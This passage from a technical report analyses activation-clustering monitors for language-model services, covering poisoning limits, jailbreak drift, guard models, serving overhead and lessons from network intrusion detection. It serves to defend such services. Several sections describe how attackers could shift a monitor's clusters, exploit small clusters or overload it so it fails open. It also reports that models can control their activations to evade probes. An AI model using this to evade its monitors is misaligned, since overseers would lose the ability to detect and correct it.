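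Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on ten days of web requests to a research institute and 20 real exploits. They calculated that an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, for the monitor to accept it. For the exploit that needed the most traffic, simulated attacks failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, close to the calculated 15.2%. These exploits started less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the boundary had to move only slightly to let them in. Five per cent of the coding assistant's traffic would be 50,000 requests a day, which would be hard to send unnoticed.

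The simplest version of the limit assumes that the monitor accepts every ordinary request. In practice, a centre that has moved may start to reject some of them, and rejected requests no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the monitor rejects more than a share α of harmless requests, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops the updates. The limit becomes

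D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before using it for updates, so that the rejection rate can be estimated reliably. On a language-model service, the operator would also need a sample of requests known to be harmless, and a product launch could trigger the safeguard as easily as an attack.

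The proofs make four other assumptions:

- The original reference set contains no attacks.
- The average of ordinary traffic doesn't change.
- The acceptance radius stays fixed.
- The attacker knows the monitor's method and its current state.

The fourth assumption is deliberately pessimistic, which strengthens the result, but a live service can easily violate the other three. If a misuse campaign was already under way when the operator built the clusters, the starting point is wrong. If ordinary traffic drifts, the centre follows it, and the total movement can exceed the limit without any attack. CluStream sets each cluster's boundary at a multiple of its radius, so accepted requests can change the boundary as well as the centre. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because automatic updates would let attackers manipulate it.

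Using many clusters weakens the protection further. Suppose an attacker sends 500 of the coding assistant's million daily requests. With one centre for all traffic, ν is 0.05% and the limit is 0.0005 radii. If all 500 go to a small cluster that receives 1,000 ordinary requests a day, ν for that cluster is a third and the limit is half a radius. The operator therefore has to cap each user's share within every cluster, and should update small clusters more slowly or only after review.

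The limit also doesn't apply to new clusters. If the monitor promotes a group of repeated outliers to a cluster, it can start accepting requests many radii away from every existing centre without moving any of them. Caps on movement are therefore of little use unless a person approves promotions.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

The proofs cover an attacker who adapts while ordinary traffic stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* studied jailbreaks and harmless requests that both changed over time, but its attackers didn't respond to the detector. The data covered February to December 2023 and contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The detector was a small language model that classified the text of each prompt. A version trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

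The researchers compared this fixed detector with two versions that they retrained every week. One learned from correct human labels for all the earlier data. The other labelled each week's prompts itself and added them to its training data as if the labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector's recall over the whole period was 95.8%, and both retrained versions reached 99.7%. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's attacks.

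Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% using human labels. Retraining monthly reduced the self-labelling detector's recall to 95.6%, almost the same as never retraining. Keeping only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also lowered recall, even with a full month of initial labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%.

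The result most relevant to activations came from a version that trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model, which resembles an activation probe. At a false positive rate of 1%, the fixed classifier had a recall of 96.4%. Training on human labels raised recall to 99.9%, but self-labelling lowered it to 95.6%. Learning from live traffic can therefore make an activation monitor worse even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

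Self-labelling also does little against a sudden change in attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes handling such changes with active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect rather than its appearance. When a reply appears harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks in the main data at a false positive rate of 1%.

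The researchers also tried two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector. Before approving any new cluster, an operator could use a similar test on a few of its requests. The test would miss a campaign in which the model's answer to each request is harmless on its own.

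The speed of drift in these results is uncertain because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated. The researchers drew them from 76 templates, using votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how popular each template was on a given day. Attackers who knew a detector was learning from its own labels might also change their prompts in ways the votes don't reflect.

### Treating unfamiliar requests as harmful

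Attacks can also change abruptly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised 100 plainly worded harmful prompts in three ways. LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model, blocked 72% of the originals but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised versions. The researchers' own guard, AdaptiveGuard, flags unfamiliar prompts and then learns to block them.

They trained a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the guard, using about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts. For each new prompt, the system averages the activations in the guard's second-to-last layer and calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. If the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and updates the guard slightly on it.

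The detector had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8% on 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 familiar prompts. That precision implies about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the familiar prompts. The test was favourable because the guard had already trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input. Its ordinary training prompts were also all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks are much longer, so length alone may have made some jailbreaks stand out.

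Yang and colleagues updated the guard with one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others that used the same kind of attack. The guard learned quickly, reaching its best recall after a median of two updates, although the hardest attack took 38. These updates changed only a small set of added parameters, and the guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% on familiar prompts. The score fell to 80% when they updated the whole guard instead.

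However, every prompt used for these updates was a jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. Yang and colleagues didn't test what the guard would learn from harmless prompts that were merely new. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the coding assistant would flag about 35,000 harmless requests a day and at most 10 harmful ones. A guard trained to block every flagged request would therefore learn almost entirely from false positives. For example, it could learn to block a new language when users first write in it.

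AdaptiveGuard does the reverse of promoting repeated outliers. It treats unfamiliar requests as attacks from the start, so they also need review before it learns from them.

### Outside users and the monitored model

So far, the adversary has been an outside user who sends requests and reads replies but can't see the activations, clusters or scores. If the monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, the adversary is the system that computes the activations, and the same defences work differently against it.

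Secrecy makes it harder for outside users to learn from trial and error. If the assistant refuses a request the moment it crosses the threshold, users can work out roughly where the threshold lies. The operator can make this harder by delaying some account suspensions and giving the same message for every kind of refusal. But a determined attacker may learn a lot from public documents or from an open model similar to the one in use. The operator should therefore follow Kloft and Laskov and set caps on updates as if the attacker knew everything.

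A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. Two clusterers that learn from the same traffic will probably drift in the same direction, so a frozen text classifier would be a better second monitor. A second monitor also adds false alarms.

Random audits, in which people read a random sample of accepted requests, don't depend on the monitor's scores. They help protect the reference set from attacks that make up a large share of an update. If 10% of the requests in a planned update belong to a campaign, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. Rare individual attacks are much harder to catch this way. If 10 in every million requests are harmful, a daily sample of 500 would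 include one about once every 200 days.

The model is a harder adversary because it can partly influence what the monitor reads. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 25 open models they tested could partly control their activations when instructed to, and that this could defeat several kinds of activation monitor on simple tasks. The control was coarse, the concepts were harmless, and the monitors had no special protection against evasion. None of the monitors used clustering, and the results don't show that models do this without an instruction. The paper also cites earlier work in which models trained to evade probes succeeded.

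Keeping the monitor's details out of training documents and prompts could prevent a model from using them. But secrecy gives little protection if developers use the monitor's score as a training signal. Training would then favour any change that lowers the score, including changes to the activations that leave the harmful behaviour intact. Kowalski and colleagues recommend against training models on activation monitors, and suggest measuring how well each new generation of models can control its activations.

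Several monitors that read the same activations could fail together, so at least one should read something else, such as the commands an agent runs or the files it changes. Developers could also keep one monitor out of training and model selection and use it only to check the others. Neither measure would help if the harmful behaviour left no trace in anything the monitors read.

Random audits of the model should check the results of its work as well as its words. A reviewer who reruns an agent's tests or inspects its code changes may find sabotage that the activation monitor scored as normal. Audits can't reveal a harmful tendency that has not yet affected the model's behaviour, and they may miss one that appears only in rare situations.

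Caps on each user's share offer no protection when the model itself misbehaves, because the same model computes the activations for every account. In the formula above, ν then approaches 1 and the limit on movement disappears. If a new version of the model consistently behaved badly, a clusterer built from its live traffic would treat that behaviour as normal from the first day. To detect it, the operator would need a reference set built from tasks whose results people had checked.

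## Compute, memory and latency

The monitor, including any frozen copy of the clusters that the operator keeps for comparison, has to run alongside the model while it serves users. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and activations with 8,192 coordinates, a monitor with 1,000 clusters adds about 0.02% to the operations per token. The distance to one cluster centre takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per coordinate, so all 1,000 distances take about 25 million operations per token. The model itself takes about 140 billion, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition.

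The way the monitor measures spread has a much larger effect on the cost. The table assumes 4 bytes per stored number.

| Distance | Operations per token | Compared with the model | Memory for 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to each centre | 25 million | 0.02% | 33 MB |
| Diagonal covariance | 33 million | 0.02% | 65.5 MB |
| Full covariance | 134 billion | 96% | 268 GB |
| Full covariance after projection to 32 dimensions | 2.7 million | 0.002% | 5 MB |

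A full covariance matrix takes 268 MB per cluster. A thousand of them would need almost twice as much memory as the model, which takes 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and would nearly double the computation. Projecting each activation to 32 dimensions first takes about half a million operations and shrinks each matrix to 4 KB, but it may discard the direction that distinguishes a harmful request. Diagonal covariances avoid that risk. Even with a thousand clusters at each of 80 layers, which is typical for a model of this size, they would add less than 2% to the computation and take 5.2 GB.

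### Moving the data

At 2 bytes per coordinate, one layer's activation takes about 16 KB per token. A server that processes 1,000 tokens a second produces 16 MB of activations a second, which it can easily handle. A fleet of 1,000 such servers produces 16 GB a second, or 1.4 million GB a day.

Some services are far larger. In its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Alphabet reported that customers were using its models through direct connections to process more than 16 billion tokens a minute. O’Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, put the figure at nearly 32 billion by October, or about 530 million a second. If each token produced one activation of the size assumed here, the service would generate almost 9,000 GB of activations a second.

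Each server therefore has to summarise its own activations. Once it has found the cluster nearest to an activation, it can send the cluster's number and the distance, which take 8 bytes instead of the activation's 16,384.

The same reasoning applies inside a server, where a slower link connects each GPU to the rest of the machine. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a library that copies activations across this link while the model runs. Copying activations from every layer slowed live serving by about 6% on average. In a stress test with 325 reading points, the GPU produced data faster than the link could carry it, and processing took roughly seven to eight times as long. Skipping some requests cut one such slowdown from 692% to 56%. A clusterer that calculates distances on the GPU would avoid most of this traffic.

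### Merging summaries across servers

Because counts, sums and sums of squares are additive, a central machine can combine the summaries from many servers exactly, provided that each cluster number refers to the same cluster on every server. The simplest way to ensure this is to give every server the same frozen centres. Each server assigns its requests to those centres and keeps separate totals for the new requests. The central machine adds up these totals, and the operator can use them to prepare the next version of the clusters. If each server moved its own centres instead, the central machine would first have to match the clusters across servers.

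The totals for 1,000 clusters take about 65.5 MB per server. If 1,000 servers sent them every minute, the combined traffic would be 1.1 GB a second. Sending them every hour would reduce that to 18 MB a second. The counts alone take 4 KB per server, so every server could send them each second for a combined 4 MB a second. Change detectors could then work on nearly live counts while the full totals arrive hourly.

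Local detectors would be much slower. In the earlier example, CUSUM took 5 minutes to detect a cluster doubling from 1% to 2% of traffic. If 100 servers shared that traffic equally and each ran its own detector, a typical server would need more than 8 hours.

New groups are harder to find between merges. If an attacker sends 40 similar requests in an hour and the service spreads them at random over 100 servers, there is only about a 7% chance that any server receives four or more. Each server would report a few isolated outliers, and the group would appear only when the central machine clustered all the servers' outliers. Hourly merging also discards the order of requests within the hour, so the operator can't tell whether the 40 requests arrived in one burst or at regular intervals.

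Servers may also receive different kinds of traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which analyses a year of requests to a commercial service, describes the benefits of routing related requests to the same machine. One server may therefore handle most of a large customer's work, and a new routing rule can change its mix of clusters even if users' behaviour stays the same. Merging cluster counts across servers removes this source of false alarms.

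### Finding the right activation

A serving engine is the software that runs a model for many users at once. It processes tokens from many requests together in each forward pass to use the GPU efficiently. One pass might contain 500 tokens from a new prompt and one token from each of 60 replies in progress. The next pass may contain a different set of requests in a different order.

The monitor must match each activation to its request. Undercurrent, Khatri's library for reading activations during live use, repeats this matching at every forward pass. It takes the engine's list of requests, the number of tokens already processed for each, and the number of each request's tokens in the current pass, then labels every row of activations with a request and a position. A mistake could attribute one user's alarm to another user.

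Monitoring code can also easily copy the wrong vector. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, the layers of Llama-type models return the residual stream in two parts. Code that copies only the first part gets the layer's latest adjustment instead of the running total. Khatri added the two parts and checked the sum against a second engine, using two tiny models with random weights. The activations agreed to within the required 0.1%.

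Even correct code can give slightly different results in different engines. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, a library that researchers often use offline. Spanioli and David compared their classifiers' decisions in the same two engines and found that 14 of 7,014 differed. An operator can avoid this source of error by building the reference set in the engine that serves users.

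### Prompts that the engine has already processed

Each layer computes vectors called keys and values from every token, and the model needs them to process later tokens. As *FrontierReplay* (2026) explains, many engines keep these vectors after a request ends. If a new request starts with the same text, the engine reuses them and processes only the rest. This saves a lot of computation, but the engine doesn't recompute the activations for the shared text, so the monitor can't read them.

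*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 coding sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The inference engines reused 95.7% of all prompt tokens. A typical call had about 119,000 reused tokens, 875 new ones and 214 tokens of output. Because the engine doesn't recompute activations for reused tokens, a monitor that averaged activations over the prompt would read less than 1% of it in a typical call.

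The average would also depend on how long the user had been away. Engines delete stored keys and values after a while, and Zhu and colleagues found that most failures to reuse them came after a person had paused between requests. Two identical conversations could therefore get different scores if one user took longer to reply.

Reading only the last token of the prompt avoids this, because the engine has to process that token to start the reply. Monitors that need the earlier tokens can store those tokens' scores. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out that the stored vectors for a stretch of text never depend on what follows, and the same is true of activations. The monitor can therefore score the text once and save the result with the keys and values. It should also save the version of the clusters, since updating them would make the score out of date.

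The operator could store the activations themselves. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a store that files them under the same labels as the keys and values. In a model like Llama 3 70B, keys and values take about 328 KB per token, and adding one layer's activations would increase storage by 5%. The activations for 119,000 tokens would take almost 2 GB. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes a similar feature built into the vLLM engine. Its first version saves only prompt tokens and pauses processing while it writes to disk, so it is better suited to building a reference set than to live monitoring.

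Clustering the stored keys or values would need no extra storage. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes both as linear projections of the activations, but they usually have fewer coordinates, so some information is lost. A fourth option is to run a short piece of text after the stored prompt, as *Prefix Probing* (2025) does. The monitor could then read an activation from that text, and this activation can draw on the whole prompt. Ten extra tokens would add about 1% to the 1,089 that the engine processes in a typical coding-agent call.

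Engines can also share stored vectors. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes storage that other servers can still use after the server that filled it is gone. The server that answers a request may never have processed the start of the prompt, so any saved scores must also be in the shared storage.

### Measured overhead

GateWatch, a system of small logical rules, gives the best evidence on running many monitors at once. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of its classifiers alongside Gemma-2-9B in vLLM on one A100 GPU. Although the classifiers read all 42 layers and every token, the model kept 97–98% of its normal throughput and at least 99.8% of the memory available for keys and values. At eight requests a second, the slowest 1% of decoding times rose by 5.5%, compared with 23.7% for small neural networks doing the same job.

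GateWatch is fast because it never stores whole activations. It calculates the few features its rules use as each layer runs, shares them between classifiers, and keeps less than 1 KB per request. Just holding the activations from all 42 layers until the end of each pass reduced throughput by 7.2%.

A simpler test from the same experiments is the closest match to a clusterer. It ran 1,000 linear classifiers on the last token at one layer and reduced throughput by 1.5–1.9%. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Computing the squared distance between a centre c and an activation x takes almost the same calculation, because c·x is the only term that must be computed for each pair. The classifiers' arithmetic would be only about 0.04% of the model's even if they scored every token, so most of the slowdown probably came from moving data and starting extra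 operations on the GPU.

A clusterer might therefore reduce throughput by one or two per cent, about a hundred times what the operation count suggests but still acceptable. This estimate excludes the work of updating clusters. Spanioli and David also switched off the reuse of stored prompts in their throughput tests, and only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch classifiers were real. The rest were synthetic copies used to measure overhead, not accuracy.

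Undercurrent has much weaker evidence on speed. Khatri tested it on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using a laptop without a GPU. Each run generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts. With up to eight probes attached, throughput stayed within 7% of normal, which was too close to the usual variation between runs to show any effect. Timing the probes directly was more informative, showing that eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model took. Khatri makes no claim about GPUs, where the model is faster and the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token.

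### Deciding in time, and what happens when the monitor fails

Zhu and colleagues measured typical speeds of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, or about 21 and 29 milliseconds per token. If a monitor has to approve each token before the model generates the next, it can use only a small part of that time. In vLLM, waiting for one request also delays every other request in the same pass. According to Khatri, a stopped reply usually runs for at least one more token, because the engine has already scheduled that token.

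A clusterer that sends unusual requests for review doesn't need to delay the reply. The Undercurrent library can queue activations and process them separately, but if the monitor can't keep up, the library has to drop activations or slow the model down. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token. Dropping activations that didn't fit in the queue kept the model at its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations. Waiting for the probe preserved all of them but reduced throughput by 53%.

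Dropped activations are a particular problem for a clusterer because they can distort its counts. Yu and colleagues' library can drop the newest requests first when overloaded. If a burst of similar requests caused the overload, the monitor would undercount the cluster that was growing. Dropping requests at random and recording how many were lost would keep each cluster's share roughly correct.

The operator also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes or takes too long. Undercurrent can either let the reply continue (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). If it fails closed, a monitor fault would cause an outage for every user. Failing open makes more sense for a clusterer whose alarms only lead to review, but an attacker could try to overload the monitor and then send harmful requests unchecked. The operator can limit this risk by recording which requests had no score and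 running their text through the model again later to score it.

### Review, refitting and private data

The second-stage review is likely to use more resources than the clustering. If the monitor flags 1% of requests and a model of the same size processes them again in full, the review adds roughly 1% to the computation, about 50 times as much as calculating the distances. Human review costs far more, given the earlier estimate of 42 shifts a day for 10,000 alarms.

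The operator also has to refit the clusters after every model update, and updates are frequent. Zhu and colleagues' data covers more than 20 model versions from two companies in about eight months. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents another tool for reading activations in vLLM, describes new model releases every few weeks. A company that offers several models needs separate clusters for each.

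A refit takes little computation. If the reference set contains a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, the new model has to process a billion tokens. The fleet described above could do this in 17 minutes, or 1% of it could do so in 28 hours. Checking the results takes longer, because people would need 167 hours to approve 1,000 new clusters at 10 minutes each.

The operator could reduce that work by storing the requests in each approved cluster. After an update, the new model processes the same requests, and their average activation becomes the cluster's new centre. Reviewers then need to check only the clusters whose members no longer lie close together. Duan's method of realigning new activations with old ones might save even more work, but there is no known test of it on clusters. Either way, the operator needs to recalibrate the alarm thresholds.

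Refitting from stored requests means keeping at least a sample of users' text. The summaries can also reveal information about individual users. A cluster with one member has that request's exact activation as its centre. If a server sends its totals just before and just after a single request, subtracting the first set from the second also recovers the activation. Khatri notes that activations derive from what users write, and recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it.

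Sending totals only for clusters with at least, say, 20 new requests would hide most individual activations, but it would also hide the small new groups that are most important to find for safety monitoring. The operator could send those groups separately, with tighter access and a short deletion deadline. Deleting stored text after 30 days would still leave a month of requests for each refit, but rare harmless requests that last appeared two months ago would look new again after the next model update.

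## Anomaly detection in network security and other live services

Security teams have looked for unusual behaviour on computers since the 1980s. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed software that uses a computer's activity records to compare each user's behaviour with a statistical profile of what that user normally does. Someone using a stolen account would probably behave differently from its owner, so the software could detect the theft without a description of the attack.

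One of Denning's tests flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, whatever their distribution. At d = 4, the test could flag up to 6.25% of values, or 62,500 of the coding assistant's million daily requests. It would flag only about 63 if the values followed a bell curve, but an operator can't assume they do.

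Researchers built many anomaly detectors over the next two decades, but few security teams used them. Most relied on tools that search for known attack patterns. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons: normal traffic varies too much, errors have serious consequences, detectors flag anomalies without explaining them, and good test data is scarce. Monitoring language models involves the same problems, though some are easier for the operator to handle and others are harder.

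### Unusual but harmless traffic

Network traffic can change sharply within minutes for harmless reasons, such as a large download or a new program. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how much work harmless activity creates for a real security team. They analysed 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Fixed rules generated the alerts, not an anomaly detector, but the security team still had to separate odd activity from dangerous activity.

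The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were related to successful attacks. This is an example of Axelsson's base-rate problem on a real network. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule worked correctly but the activity was legitimate. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 24% remained unexplained. Security testers hired by the centre caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Some of the unexplained alerts came from scanners that other departments set up without telling the security team.

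Similar cases would arise with an activation monitor. For example, a company's own safety testers might send thousands of jailbreaks in an afternoon, which would form a large new cluster. The operator could keep a list of test accounts, but would rely on other teams to report them.

A language-model operator has some advantages over a network team. The same model turns every request into a vector of fixed length, and the operator can usually read the full text, while network traffic comes from many kinds of device and is often encrypted. But nobody can list every subject that people may legitimately ask a general assistant about, whereas a network team can list the machines allowed to run scans.

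### The cost of errors and the lack of test data

Sommer and Paxson contrasted intrusion detection with product recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm. A false security alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be very expensive. At the supercomputing centre, an automatic system handled about 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,000 a day, or more than 1,400 for each of the nine people on the security team.

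A network alert often lacks the information an analyst needs, and Yang and colleagues found that investigating a successful attack took 53 days on average. A language-model operator can reduce the work false alarms create for people by having a second model read the flagged conversation. But the second model can't always judge a user's purpose from the conversation, so people will still have to review some of the difficult cases.

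The network monitor also missed four of the eleven attacks that succeeded during the four years. In seven of the eleven, the attackers used existing user accounts, which made the break-in hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Most of the useful alerts came after the break-in, when attackers used the compromised machines to scan other computers or guess passwords. Attackers who took only a few passwords or meeting notes set off no useful alerts. Similarly, a clusterer might miss a harmful request that resembles ordinary work but detect the unusual commands that an agent runs afterwards.

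Yang and colleagues also looked for combinations of rare alerts. They scored each type of alert by how rare it was overall, then added up the scores of the types that occurred on each computer each day. All three attacks they could test this way were clear outliers. A clusterer could score sessions in a similar way, so that visits to several rare clusters would count as more unusual than many visits to one.

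However, three attacks are too few to estimate recall precisely. Even if a detector caught all three, its true recall could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Such small samples are hard to avoid when attacks are rare, and four years of records from a large network provided only these three for the test.

The research that Sommer and Paxson criticised often relied on simulated traffic from the late 1990s. A language-model operator can create better test data by running known attacks through the current model and recording the activations. This produces plenty of harmful examples, but they may contain superficial clues, such as the fixed strings that Abbasi and colleagues found in AgentDojo. Tests also need realistic harmless traffic, which companies rarely share because it contains private conversations.

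### What analysts do with alarms

The remaining problem is explaining what an anomaly means. A detector can show that a connection was unusual, but an analyst needs to know whether someone broke in. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, and interviews with 21 people from seven centres. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed.

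The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were benign triggers. For example, a shop that sold a product called a "drop table" set off an alarm with every sale, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The team couldn't switch off the rule without missing real attacks.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used security tools based on machine learning. One interviewee expected such tools to raise many false alarms because people don't do the same things every day. Others said that they lacked past data for training and that no independent body existed to approve the models. Interviewees also distrusted conventional tools that gave no reason for an alarm. The samples are small and mostly from the security industry in Europe, but the complaints closely match Sommer and Paxson's explanation.

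People can also make the right decision without understanding the alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six real cases from their own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. They got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%), but explained only 22 of those 60 correctly. Since four of the six alarms were false, always answering "false" would have been right 67% of the time.

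Three analysts dismissed a real alarm about a computer contacting an attacker's server. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or in a database of the company's equipment. More experience or confidence didn't reliably lead to better explanations.

When a reviewer wrongly dismisses a network alarm, a later alarm may still reveal the attack, but wrongly approving a new cluster stops the monitor from flagging any similar requests. The operator should therefore record the reason for each approval, and a second reviewer could check whether the example requests support that reason.

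### Stream clustering on company computers

The stream-clustering methods described earlier have been tested at least once on real security data. *DenDrift* (Sedaghatbaf, Ranta-aho and colleagues, 2021) used logs from F-Secure, a Finnish security company that wanted to group computers by the programs they ran. The logs covered 92 days, about 2,000 computers and roughly a million programs.

DenDrift processes one day at a time:

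1. It builds a table of how often each computer ran each program.
2. It compresses the table to a few numbers per computer, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method describes each computer as a sum of common patterns of program use.
3. It applies a Page–Hinkley test to each number to find computers whose behaviour has changed.
4. If enough computers have changed, it waits for the changes to settle and uses a second set of tests to compare behaviour before and after.
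5. If behaviour has returned to its earlier pattern, it treats the event as a temporary outlier. If not, it restarts DenStream and the tests so that they learn the new pattern.

On day 43, more than 100 computers changed, and the researchers traced this to a pilot test that had started a few days earlier. On day 72, more than 150 changed briefly. The version with ten numbers per computer detected this, but the version with two did not.

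The result is encouraging for detecting changes across many users, since the pilot was a real event and the researchers could identify it. But they ran DenDrift on stored logs, and the data had no attack labels. They reported that restarting DenStream after day 43 improved its accuracy by about 10%, but they took the "correct" labels from the matrix factorisation itself, so this accuracy measures agreement between two ways of grouping the data rather than the ability to find attackers.

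Automatic restarts would also be dangerous in a safety monitor. If an attacker permanently changed the behaviour of 100 computers, DenDrift would learn the new behaviour as normal. An attack on one computer would not trigger DenDrift's test for widespread change. DenStream might still mark that computer as an outlier, but the experiments didn't measure this. An operator could still distinguish temporary from lasting changes, but require a person to approve any restart.

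### Anomaly scores alongside fraud models

The case for keeping anomaly scores is stronger in payment fraud detection, because companies can combine them with models trained on known fraud. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues tested this in *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2021). They calculated how unusual each card transaction was at several levels of detail, then gave these scores to a classifier trained on labelled transactions. The combination improved detection on stored data from real transactions, but this was not a live trial.

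The same approach could work for language models. A clusterer could pass its distances to an activation probe instead of raising its own alarms, and the probe would learn from labelled examples how much weight to give the distances. Feng and colleagues got a similar benefit when they added the Mahalanobis distance to a guard model's score.

Fraud teams also have better feedback than a language-model operator would. Cardholders report payments they didn't make, so the company eventually learns about many of its mistakes. It can also easily check a suspicious payment by messaging the cardholder. Someone who uses a language model to write malware has no reason to report it, and the victim may never know that a model was involved.

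### Clustering text on a commercial platform

The closest deployed method to the proposed monitor is one that clusters text embeddings rather than activations from the model that serves users. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes 18 months of its use on a monitoring platform sold by the company Fiddler. Most of the researchers worked for Fiddler, so their account of the method's benefits isn't independent.

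The method runs k-means once on a baseline set of embeddings and records the share of texts in each cluster. It then assigns new texts to the same fixed centres and compares the new shares, Q, with the old ones, P. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P,Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the average of Pᵢ and Qᵢ. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of texts have no clusters in common.

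This measure works best for changes in common topics. If the coding assistant's network-scanning cluster doubles from 1% to 2% of traffic, and the other clusters shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.0012. If a broad topic grows from 30% to 40%, the divergence is 0.008, more than six times as large. An operator looking for misuse should therefore also monitor each cluster's count separately.

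Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Using more clusters made it more sensitive, but the gains levelled off at 6 to 10 clusters. This suggests that a few clusters are enough to detect large changes, such as 60% of posts coming from science newsgroups in one test. Ten clusters may not be enough for a safety monitor, because if they were equal in size, a small attack would be mixed with 10% of all traffic. In the earlier CUSUM example, a rise from 10% to 10.01% took about eight months to detect.

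Results also depended on the embedding. Three general-purpose text embeddings performed well on all the datasets, while BERT, an older language model, did well in some tests and badly in others. BERT's vectors are probably the most similar to raw activations, because its original training didn't teach it to compare whole texts. Its uneven results are another reason to test how well a model's activations reflect changes in traffic before relying on them.

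Gupta and colleagues monitored searches on a popular online design platform. They built clusters from 500,000 searches, then followed 1.3 million more over two and a half months, calculating one divergence per day. The divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a single cluster, which contained gibberish and searches in languages other than English. A change in how the platform processed those searches had caused the increase.

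This is good evidence that clustering can help people find the cause of a real change. But Gupta and colleagues give no figures for false alarms or missed changes, and the live case involved no attack. They found that users wanted to know why the divergence had risen, so Fiddler added example texts and a list of the most distinctive words for each cluster, along with a two-dimensional map of old and new data. An activation monitor could provide the same information only if the operator kept some of the users' text.

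### Tracking changes in hosted models

Anomaly detection has also worked on live language models, but to detect changes in the model rather than in its users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the connections through which customers use hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token.

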